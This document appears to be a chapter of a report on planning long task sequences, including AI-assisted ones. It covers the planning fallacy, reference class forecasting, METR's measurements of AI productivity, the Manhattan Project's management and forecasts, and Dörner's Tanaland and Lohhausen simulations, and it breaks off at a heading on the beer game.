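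Lee and colleagues have so far used these altered games mainly to test AI systems. In a small human trial, ten people answered 24 questions about how unaltered games would develop. The group's average forecast scored about the same as assigning equal probability to every possible answer. Lee and colleagues treat this trial only as a check that people can take the test. They also warn that skill at the game may not carry over to a world with human opponents, because the game's rule-based players do not adapt as people do.

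## Project plans, from student theses to AI-assisted software

Forecasters of world politics mostly predict events outside their control. A planner also has to predict the team's own work, including how long each step will take and what it will cost. People make large errors in these predictions, mostly in the same direction, even though they control much of what happens.

### The planning fallacy

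The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the *planning fallacy* in a 1979 paper on intuitive prediction as the tendency to underestimate a project's time and cost despite knowing that similar projects overran. Their examples were scientists and writers, who keep setting hopeful deadlines after years of missing them. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the fallacy to the kind of information people use. Someone who takes the *inside view* considers the project's parts, the people available and the obstacles they can imagine, while someone who takes the *outside view* looks at how similar projects turned out.

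Kahneman had made the mistake himself, on a team writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) retells the story in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. One member then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how comparable teams had fared. The expert, who had known their record but had not used it until asked, recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The expert also thought that this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

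Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured the effect in 1994 with 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses. The students predicted when they would be done and gave dates for the best and worst cases.

| Prediction or result | Average days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as it possibly could | 27.4 |
| Most realistic prediction | 33.9 |
| If everything went as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 |
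| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had thought most realistic, and the average thesis took a week longer than the average worst-case estimate. Building a schedule around a team's pessimistic estimate therefore gives a planner little protection against delay.

Buehler and his co-authors also asked people to think aloud while making such predictions. Most talked about how they would carry out the task, and few mentioned how long earlier tasks had taken. This supports the explanation that people neglect past results because they focus on the plan itself. Drawing their attention to past results helps, at least a little. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students expected on average to outperform 84% of their peers. Ratings were 20% lower in another group that first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores.

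### Understating costs to win approval

Students have little reason to lie about their theses, but the sponsors of a railway may have good reason to deliberately understate its costs and overstate its benefits, which Flyvbjerg calls *strategic misrepresentation*. Cities compete for national funds, so a city that submits an honest estimate may lose to one that submits a misleading estimate.

Rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Rail lines also attracted about half the passengers planners had predicted, and cost forecasts had not improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg argues that poor data and weak methods cannot explain these errors. If they did, overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, and forecasts would improve as methods did.

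This argument shows that the errors are lopsided, but it does not distinguish honest optimism from deception. The distinction matters because honest planners welcome better information, while dishonest ones need independent auditors and penalties for misleading forecasts. A team seeking government approval for a sequence of AI tasks could have both problems. Its members may believe in the plan and also know that the government will not approve it if they admit how long it could take.

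Other researchers doubt that bias of either kind is the main cause. Peter Love and colleagues attribute overruns mostly to the complexity of large projects and to unforeseeable events. They also note that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that teams prepare the estimates for large projects, whereas laboratory experiments study people working alone. If they are right, planners cannot eliminate overruns by being more honest or less optimistic, and would still need to allow for them.

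### Flyvbjerg's 16,000 projects

Flyvbjerg has since collected data on more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, from Olympic Games to nuclear power stations, going back to 1910. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's 2023 book on the data, 91.5% of the projects ran over budget, over schedule or both. Fewer than 1% finished on budget and on time and also delivered the promised benefits.

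The average cost overrun was 62%. For information technology (IT) projects it was 73%, and a small group of projects accounts for all of that. The 18% of IT projects that overran their budgets by more than half overran by 447% on average. These projects alone contribute about 80 percentage points to the IT average (18% of 447), so the other 82% must have finished slightly under budget on average.

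*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) reports that these overruns follow a power law. In its simplest form, the chance that an overrun *X* exceeds some large size *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*x*/*x*₀)^(−α)

where *x*₀ is the size at which the pattern begins and α sets how quickly large overruns become rare. If α is 1, an overrun ten times as large is a tenth as common. Managers who assume the familiar bell curve will treat an overrun of 500% as practically impossible.

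Such disasters become more likely as a sequence gets longer. If each of the eight AI tasks in the vaccine programme had an independent 18% chance of a severe overrun, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.82⁸, or about 80%. AI tasks may behave quite differently from IT projects, but a planner who tests the schedule only against small delays ignores the most harmful ones.

The database has weaknesses too. The 91.5% figure counts a project that finished slightly late the same as one that cost five times its budget. It also combines 25 types of project, whose average cost overruns range from 1% to 238%. Private companies often keep their figures secret, so the database cannot be a random sample. The size of an overrun also depends on which budget it is measured against. Flyvbjerg's road and rail figures use the budget at the decision to build, so if a city later adds a station, the cost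 counts as an overrun even if nobody misjudged the original plan.

### Reference class forecasting

*Reference class forecasting* means estimating a project from the recorded results of similar past projects. Flyvbjerg divides it into three steps:

1. Choose a group of completed projects that is large enough for statistics and similar enough to the new one.
2. Work out how often those projects overran, and by how much.
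3. Adjust the new estimate to fit that record.

Suppose engineers estimate that a motorway will cost £100 million. Flyvbjerg's reference class for roads contains 172 completed projects, and 80% of them overran by no more than 32%. Adding 32% gives a budget of £132 million, and the motorway should have about an 80% chance of staying within it. A sponsor willing to accept a 50% chance would add 15% and budget £115 million. Planners call the added percentage an *uplift*.

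| Type of project | Uplift for an even chance | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

The first recorded use in practice, in 2004, was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk, making about £320 million. Consultants applied the rail uplifts instead and calculated that the line would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

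Planners can apply the same steps to time. Kahneman and Tversky's fuller procedure moves the planner's own estimate towards the average of the class. Suppose the curriculum team had guessed two years and given that guess a fifth of the weight. The teams that finished took about eight and a half years on average, so the forecast would have been 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8.5, or 7.2 years. The team would also have had to allow for a 40% chance of never finishing.

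### Britain's results

The British government made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 British transport projects approved after the change and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier study for the Treasury. Each budget was meant to have a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of the projects stayed within budget. Park also examined 68 American transport projects whose planners had used a different method. Their budgets were meant to have a 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% of the projects stayed within budget.

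The British improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The government had discarded its records of older projects, so Park took the "before" figure from a separate study of 50 large public projects, not all of them in transport. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, the type with the smallest overruns in Flyvbjerg's data. Park could include only completed projects, which leaves out many of the worst. He also measured costs from the point when the design was complete, after much of the usual increase had happened. Even so, one of the later projects overran by 176%.

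An uplift also reduces the measured overrun without reducing the actual cost. A road that costs £138 million is 38% over a budget of £100 million but less than 5% over a budget of £132 million. The larger budget helps a government decide whether the road is worth building, and a similarly adjusted schedule would help a planner decide whether to start a task sequence. But if that schedule is longer than the time available, the uplift doesn't help the planner finish sooner.

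Later research on the method has had mixed results. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, found that most comparisons favoured it. For example, it improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey. It did little to improve road forecasts in Iceland, which were already good, and a long case study of one Danish project found no improvement. A study of 57 hydropower dams concluded that the method would have stopped some bad projects, but would also have blocked some that turned out to be worth building.

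Project sponsors can also game the method by lowering their original estimate if they know that officials will add 40%. The protection therefore depends on someone independent checking both the original estimate and the uplift.

### A task sequence without precedent

Flyvbjerg thinks the method helps most when a project is new to the people planning it but others have done similar work. A city building its first tramway can learn from dozens of other cities. Our vaccine team can likewise look up how long past vaccines took and how many candidates failed at each stage.

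A sequence of AI tasks meant to end a period of danger has no obvious reference class. A planner might compare it with large software projects, international treaties or the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and each comparison would lead to a different forecast. Even within IT, the British guidance listed uplifts from 10% to 200%. The choice of class would be as open to dispute as the plan itself, and enthusiasts could choose one that favoured their plan. They would probably think first of famous successes, because people remember those better than programmes that quietly failed.

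Designers of fusion power stations have a similar problem, since nobody has built one. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to compare these stations with other projects of similar novelty and complexity, even if their subjects differ. A planner probably couldn't do better for a whole sequence of AI tasks, but the resulting range would be very wide.

A planner can also divide the plan and find a reference class for each part. Factories, clinical trials and government approvals all have long records, even when the programme that combines them is new. Some researchers have tried this in construction, using past cost deviations for separate packages of work. But when adding up the parts, the planner must also allow for delays that spread from one part to another or share a cause.

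Neither approach covers catastrophic error, because none of the past projects destroyed the world.

### How much faster did developers expect AI to make them?

Planners have a shorter record of the AI's contribution than of any other part of the schedule. Programmers have been estimating that contribution for several years, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has compared some of their estimates with recorded times.

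METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025, with tools that are now far out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as faults to fix and features to add. For each one they predicted how long it would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for that task. They defined the effect of AI as

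*S* = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers' belief after the trial | −20% | 80 |
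| Measured effect | +19% | 119 |

The programmers expected AI to save them time, and after months of work they still believed it had. But by their own records of the hours they spent, AI had slowed them down. They could not see this directly because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it.

The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with METR's 95% confidence interval running from 2% to 39%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the data and got a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how one defines the average. Lijo also calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, because nobody knows how long each task would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings, because these programmers knew their projects thoroughly and the projects had unusually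 high standards.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between the believed and measured effects is still a warning for planners. Experienced people were wrong about whether the tool had helped them with familiar work they had just finished.

### Why the 2026 estimates are harder to trust

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the new recruits 4% less (interval −15% to +9%). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

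METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speedup was probably larger. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were often the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

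Such experiments will get harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Planners may then have to rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, which were inaccurate in 2025.

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents expected the increase in value to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

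METR gives several reasons for caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

People can work three times as fast with AI without tripling the value of their work, because AI changes which tasks they choose. A researcher might have an AI build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken two days by hand, but without AI the researcher would not have bothered to make it. METR (2026) therefore expects the gain in value to lie between the speedup on the tasks people did before AI and the speedup on the tasks they do now. A planner who applies the speedup on current tasks to a whole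 programme will be too optimistic.

Time savings can also hide mistakes. Lijo proposes dividing the minutes saved per task by the number of extra undetected errors per task. If AI saves 18 minutes a task but adds three undetected errors in every hundred tasks, the result is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes, so using AI saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than ten hours to fix. If an error could be catastrophic, even a tiny increase in the error rate would outweigh almost any saving, unless delay is just as dangerous.

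### From faster tasks to faster programmes

For its newest study, a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying a whole company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

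The estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

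Output at Anthropic has grown much faster than this. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this makes researchers more than twice as productive, if the code is of the same quality and no wordier than before. Others at METR disagree. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* and found that gains in coding did not lead to equally large gains in finished software, partly because people had to review the code.

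The same arithmetic limits any programme in which AI speeds up only some of the steps. Suppose six of the vaccine programme's nine months go on animal tests, the human trial and building the factory, and AI can shorten none of these. Even if AI cut the other three months to nothing, the programme would still take six. A planner who heard that AI makes research ten times faster, and so promised a vaccine in a month, would be badly wrong even if that claim were true.

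To schedule AI-assisted work, planners need to know how long similar tasks took with AI, including the time people spent checking the result and deciding what to do next. They do not need to know how long the task would have taken without AI, so they can avoid part of the measurement problem. A team could build its own reference class by recording predicted and actual times from the first task onwards. However, the record would be short, and each new model would make the older entries less relevant.

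## The Manhattan Project as a decisive sequence of tasks

The planners of the American atomic bomb had no reference class, because nobody had built such a weapon or the factories it required. When the army took over the project in the summer of 1942, nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Three years later, the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project is the strongest historical case of a small group achieving a very large result by choosing, ordering and combining limited tasks. Its leaders were much better at completing those tasks than at agreeing on what the bomb would lead to.

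### A few planners and 130,000 workers

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, describes a short chain of command. Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard University, set the early direction. They decided broad policy with the vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had managed construction of the Pentagon, ran the whole project from September 1942. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

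The project's two largest jobs were to produce fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and to design a bomb that used it. Companies and universities took on narrower jobs under contract. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and many learned what they had been working on only when the radio reported the attack on Hiroshima. They could do their jobs without knowing the larger plan, and an AI could do a bounded task in the same way.

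The table compares some of the planners' estimates with the results.

| Estimate | When they made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb possible in 1944 | March 1942 | None until July 1945 |
| Budget of $500 million | December 1942 | $2.2 billion |
| Bombs possible in the first half of 1945 | December 1942 | First test on 16 July 1945 |
| 13,000 residents at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee | Early 1943 | 75,000 in September 1945 |
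| A uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 | August 1944 | Ready at about that date, used on 6 August |

The later forecasts of dates were good, but the project cost more than four times its first large budget. Groves kept to the schedule by spending whatever was needed, and by mid-1944 he was spending $100 million a month.

### Paying for several routes at once

In October 1942, Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate how much fissile material one bomb needed. He expected an error of perhaps 25% or 50%, but they told him their estimate was correct to within a factor of ten. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes Groves's complaint that he was like a caterer who had to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

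Nobody knew the best way to make the material either. In May 1942, a committee under Conant compared three ways of enriching uranium and one of producing plutonium. It could not identify a clear leader, so it recommended developing all four. Conant had warned Bush that unforeseen delays could put equally promising methods six months or a year apart, and that dropping some early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

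Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, describe this kind of hedge as continuing two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible. If each of *n* routes independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each route has a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64% with two routes, 78% with three and 87% with four. A fifth would add five percentage points. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, likewise concluded in the 1950s that the benefit of adding routes falls quickly after three or four. The benefit is also smaller when the routes can fail for the same reason. All the Manhattan routes needed uranium ore, for example, and none would have helped if a bomb had proved impossible.

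The hedge was valuable because the planners were poor at ranking the routes. In late 1942, a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium to matter. Conant preferred the electromagnetic method. Both methods ran into severe trouble, and a method the planners had rejected helped rescue them.

According to Lenfle, parallel work makes sense when people know too little to choose among routes and have too little time to try them one by one. With more time, they should do more research first. AI could make parallel work much cheaper, but the planner would need more time to judge the results of each extra route.

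### Factories before the science was settled

Engineers normally test a laboratory process in a small pilot plant before they build a factory. In November 1942, the planners cancelled one of the four methods, whose test machine kept breaking, and decided to take the other three straight to full scale. On 1 December, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant. Scientists in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction the next day. DuPont had estimated that mass production could begin in 1945 at the earliest, and thought the chances of meeting that date were low.

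Groves told the Chicago scientists, who could not agree on a reactor design, that even wrong decisions were better than none. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020) quotes a paper co-written by Lenfle, which reports that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear how the project really worked.

The haste led to expensive breakdowns. In the first electromagnetic plant, tanks leaked, welds failed and magnets short-circuited. Groves shut down the first production line in December 1943, and the first four lines did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would probably have revealed many of these faults at lower cost, but building one would have taken time.

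Most of these gambles risked only money and time, but one could have harmed a city. Arthur Compton, the physicist who led the reactor research, had the first experimental reactor built under the stands of a Chicago stadium without telling Groves or the committee that oversaw the science. When they found out, they feared a runaway reaction in a crowded area. Groves and a group of scientists spent several days satisfying themselves that the danger was small. The calculations behind the experiment were sound, but a subordinate had accepted a risk of catastrophic error before the planners knew of it.

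### The crisis of 1944

Los Alamos had expected to use one fairly simple bomb design, the "gun", for both uranium and plutonium. A small group worked on a harder design, "implosion", as a backup. In the spring of 1944, the laboratory received its first samples of plutonium made in a reactor, and tests showed that the gun would not work with it. The leaders gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July. The project now had no working design for a plutonium bomb, and its uranium plants were producing far too little uranium for the gun.

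Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory to the backup design within two weeks. In case the new measurements were wrong, he proposed in a letter to Groves on 18 July that the laboratory close down the old work in a way that would let it return at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month. Planners can use the same precaution whenever they have to act on a surprising result.

The uranium plants recovered because the planners began using them in sequence instead of treating them as competitors. In the first half of 1944, Oppenheimer told Groves about the navy's research on thermal diffusion, another method, which Bush and Conant had judged too slow in 1942. It was too slow to do the whole job, but it could enrich uranium slightly, giving the other plants a better starting material. In September, Groves gave a contractor ninety days to get a thermal diffusion plant running. By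 April 1945, the committee running production had confirmed the best order for passing uranium through all three plants.

The planners could combine the methods because each plant produced the same material, enriched to a different degree. Lenfle argues that earlier researchers studying parallel projects missed this possibility because they assumed that managers must eventually choose one method and abandon the others. Combining methods loses some of the protection of running them in parallel, since a fault in one plant can delay the next.

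The rescue also involved luck. President Roosevelt had ordered that the navy stay out of the project, and Groves did not know how far the navy's research had got. The method was available in 1944 only because people outside Groves's control had kept working on it.

In September 1944, the first full-scale plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, lost power within hours of starting up because an unexpected by-product was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. DuPont's engineers had built in many spare fuel tubes, although some of the scientists had complained that this was excessively cautious. The operators used the spare tubes to raise the power enough to overcome the problem. The engineers were a useful check on the scientists because they worried about different things.

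### Why the planners could recover

The planners often chose badly but caught a large share of their mistakes, which corresponds to a modest *p* and a high *c* in the arithmetic of chained decisions.

Physical tests exposed the errors, even when planners were confident in a design, because they could see whether a plant produced enriched uranium. They could then afford to act on what they had learned by rebuilding a plant, doubling its size or adding another. Failed equipment rarely did irreversible harm.

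They could also check whether they had reached the goal. On 16 July 1945, they exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, after Groves had reluctantly agreed to the cost of a test. It released as much energy as 18,600 tons of TNT, nearly four times what the theorists had estimated that spring. The error did no harm because the test supplied the true figure. The uranium bomb had no full test before it was used in war. Its designers relied on prototype trials and their own confidence, which proved justified.

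People doing the individual jobs sometimes redirected the plan. Oppenheimer ran only the Los Alamos laboratory, but he suggested using thermal diffusion at Oak Ridge. He also held a weekly meeting so that the laboratory's scientists could see how their work fitted together. An AI that stops once it completes its assigned job may not offer such suggestions, so the planner would have to ask for them.

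### Judging means and judging ends

These successes all concern the choice of tasks that would produce a bomb soonest. A planner must also judge whether the outcome is still worth pursuing and what will happen after it. Nobody could determine either of these from the project's tests.

The United States started the project because it feared Germany would build a bomb first. In 1944, the US intelligence mission ALSOS found that German work had not gone beyond the laboratory and had stalled by mid-1942, but the Americans did not slow down. In August 1944, Groves and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, recognised that Germany might surrender before any bomb was ready, which would make Japan the probable target. Gosling records this change of target but no review of whether the project should continue as its original purpose disappeared.

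Many scientists may not have known that the purpose had changed. In June 1945, a seven-member committee led by the physicist James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. Secrecy protected the project, but it probably also hid the change in purpose from people who might have questioned the goal.

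Formal discussion of how to use the bomb came late, when the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, met on 31 May 1945. Its members included Bush and Conant, and Oppenheimer and Compton were among its scientific advisers, so several people judging the bomb's use had spent years building it. Over lunch they considered demonstrating the bomb to Japan before using it on a city. They rejected the idea because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and a warning would reduce the shock.

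Eleven days later, the Chicago committee argued for a demonstration on different grounds. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) focused on the arms race that could follow the war. It argued that the United States could not prevent one by keeping secrets, because foreign scientists already understood the basic physics, or by controlling the supply of uranium, because the Soviet Union would probably find its own. It added that a larger stock of bombs would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. That left international agreement, which would require trust, and an attack on Japan without warning might destroy that trust. The report proposed showing the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

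Franck's committee added that the case for waiting was even stronger if no agreement was possible, because any public demonstration would start the race. The United States should therefore delay it and extend its lead. This argument depended on other countries not knowing that a bomb would work. The committee could not have known that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing information to the Soviet Union since 1942.

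The Interim Committee's scientific advisers replied that no demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, and the committee agreed on 21 June. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August had killed about 210,000 people by January 1946. Japan surrendered five days after the second attack, but the Soviet Union had also declared war on it, so nobody can say exactly how much the bombs contributed. An American proposal for international control failed in 1946 amid mutual suspicion between the American and Soviet governments. That fits the warning from Chicago, although the two governments might have distrusted each other just as much after a demonstration.

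### How long would the monopoly last?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the American test. The table shows what various people had expected.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | A lead of three or four years at most |
| Interim Committee | June 1945 | A lead of three to ten years |
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | Three or four years for others to overcome the head start |
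| Groves | End of the war | Twenty years |
| President Truman | End of the war | Never |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| US intelligence | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

Bush, Conant and Franck's committee were about right on how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, but Groves, who knew more than anyone about building the factories, was badly wrong. War on the Rocks attributes his estimate to a belief that Soviet industry could not give its scientists the support they needed. Knowing how hard the work had been may also have made him too sure that others would fail.

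The intelligence analysts had years to improve their forecast, but Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that it became "more precise but less accurate". The analysts repeated the 1953 date five days before the Soviet test. In the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive), they admitted that they could not determine the exact state of the Soviet programme, but still named mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. The test took place about ten months before that date.

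Steury explains that the analysts used the American project as their timetable, a reference class with one member. The Soviet programme had advantages the Americans lacked, including stolen information, published reports and the certainty that a bomb could work. The analysts also trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium. In 1947 they learned that a German factory was sending the Soviet Union about a hundred times the American output of a purified metal used in processing uranium. They reasoned that a programme as large as the shipments implied would run out of ore, and concluded that the real one must be smaller.

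The United States discovered the test only after a military weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska on 3 September. The National Security Archive reports that the director of the CIA then told Congress the agency had not been taken by surprise, since its estimate was only a "few months" out. This was roughly true of the earliest date the agency had given, but the date it had considered most probable was almost four years late.

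The Manhattan Project therefore achieved its immediate goal but not lasting safety. Bush and Conant had warned in September 1944 that only international agreements could protect the country from an arms race. That same month, Roosevelt and British prime minister Winston Churchill rejected a proposal by the physicist Niels Bohr to share atomic knowledge openly. Some people inside the project had good foresight, but they did not make the final decisions.

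### One famous success

Historians and management researchers study the Manhattan Project because it worked. If they studied only successes, every method would appear to succeed, however often it had failed elsewhere. To estimate how often urgent, well-funded attempts to build something unprecedented succeed, they would need a list of such attempts drawn up without knowing the results, and nobody has one.

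The other wartime bomb programmes are poor comparisons. Only the American programme succeeded during the war, but most of the others lacked its resources. Germany occupied France in 1940, Britain could not spare the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival, and Japan ran short of materials. The United States was also protected by two oceans, so no enemy could bomb its factories. A planner trying to change the balance of power with AI might have rivals who could interfere.

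Even the Manhattan Project could have gone differently. Suppose its full result had depended on the backup bomb design, the navy's research and DuPont's spare tubes, and each had an independent 70% chance of being available and working. The chance of all three would have been about 34%, though nobody knows the true probabilities.

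## Simulated towns, supply chains and AI races

In a simulation, researchers can give dozens of people the same starting position, let each choose one intervention after another, and compare the results. They can't rerun a real project, such as the Manhattan Project, with different leaders. The simulated system reacts to every choice, often after a delay. Of the evidence on strategic judgment, these experiments come closest to directing a sequence of AI tasks, although the players are usually beginners and their mistakes harm nobody.

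### Famine in Tanaland

In the 1970s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues built a computer model of Tanaland, an imaginary farming region in Africa. They gave each player dictatorial powers and the task of improving the inhabitants' well-being. Players could fertilise fields, dig irrigation channels, build roads and pay for medical care. They had six planning sessions over ten simulated years, and at each one they could change or cancel their earlier measures.

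A summary of Dörner's book on this research, *The Logic of Failure* (2011), reports that the first three sessions usually went well, with food supplies growing and people living longer. Then, typically in the 88th month, famine broke out and the farming population fell below its original level. In some games the cattle starved or the groundwater ran out. Only one player ended with a stable population living significantly better than before.

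Dörner's explanation, quoted in *Sim City* (2022), was that the food supply had grown linearly while the population grew exponentially. Suppose a region has 600 people and enough food for 1,000. Each year, the player's measures add food for another 100 people, but the population grows by 20%. After six years, the region has about 1,790 people and enough food for 1,600.

| Year | Population | People the food can support | Surplus |
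|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 864 | 1,200 | 336 |
| 4 | 1,244 | 1,400 | 156 |
| 5 | 1,493 | 1,500 | 7 |
| 6 | 1,792 | 1,600 | −192 |

For five years everyone has enough to eat, so a player who looks only at the present sees nothing wrong. By the sixth year it is too late for measures that take years to work. Most players never asked about the limits on water and land, though they could have found out.

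### Forty-eight mayors of Lohhausen

Dörner's best-known experiment used a model of Lohhausen, a small town that owned a watch factory. According to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), another summary of the book, 48 people each served as mayor for ten simulated years. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, add that the players were students, the model had more than 2,000 variables and the ten years took ten hours to play. Many mayors ruined the town, with businesses failing and unemployment out of control, while others governed it well.

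To find out why, the researchers recorded the players' questions, reasoning and decisions. Dörner's lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (1983), on thinking and acting under uncertainty, compared the best players with the worst.

| Behaviour | Best players | Worst players |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, after the early sessions | Fewer and more detailed | More and less detailed |
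| Response to an answer | Often repeated it in their own words | Did so less often |
| Aims | Worked out exactly what they wanted and kept to it | Turned to whichever problem looked worst |
| Topics | Stayed with one and came back to it | Changed quickly, or got lost in details |
| Decisions | Many, with several supporting each aim | Fewer, and unconnected |
| Their own methods | Stopped to question them | Seldom did so |

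Dörner compared the worst players' approach to a repair service. They worked on the most obvious fault and dropped it as soon as another looked more urgent. A vaccine team would do the same if it ordered a new candidate after one bad test result, then switched to work on the factory after a complaint about costs, without finishing either.

Good players also compared the expected and actual results of most of their decisions. Poor players, who were sometimes most certain when they were completely wrong, often formed a theory of the town and either never tested it or looked only for confirming cases.

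When things went badly, some players threatened to execute factory workers for sabotage or, in another simulation, turned a village into a forced-labour camp surrounded by barbed wire. One player, told of a famine, said the people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Others got headaches, missed appointments or wanted to discuss the purpose of the experiment instead of the town's problems. Dörner and Funke call this an "emergency reaction", in which people under pressure reflect less, act faster, take more risks, break more rules and test fewer of their ideas. A planner may therefore be most likely to make a catastrophic error just after an earlier task has failed.

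The comparison between good and bad mayors is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Dörner compared the two extremes, which made the differences look larger than they would among ordinary players. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since the mayor of a thriving town has little reason to change course. A reader's *notes on the logic of failure* (2016) recommends treating the experiments as exploratory, because the researchers looked for patterns only after seeing the results. The same reader suspected that the experimenters could influence which behaviour succeeded. A computer calculated the effects of each decision, so they could not easily do this during play, but they had written the model it used. Dörner's team designed Tanaland so that most people would fail, so the number of famines does not show how often real planners fail.

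Dörner's early conclusion about intelligence also needs revising. Staying calm and switching easily between detailed analysis and a broader view predicted who would govern Lohhausen well, but ordinary intelligence tests did not. *The Impact of Symmetry*, a later study of such tasks, attributes the weak link with intelligence to design flaws and unreliable scoring in the early simulations. Scores on better-designed simulations correlated moderately to strongly with other mental abilities.

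### The beer game

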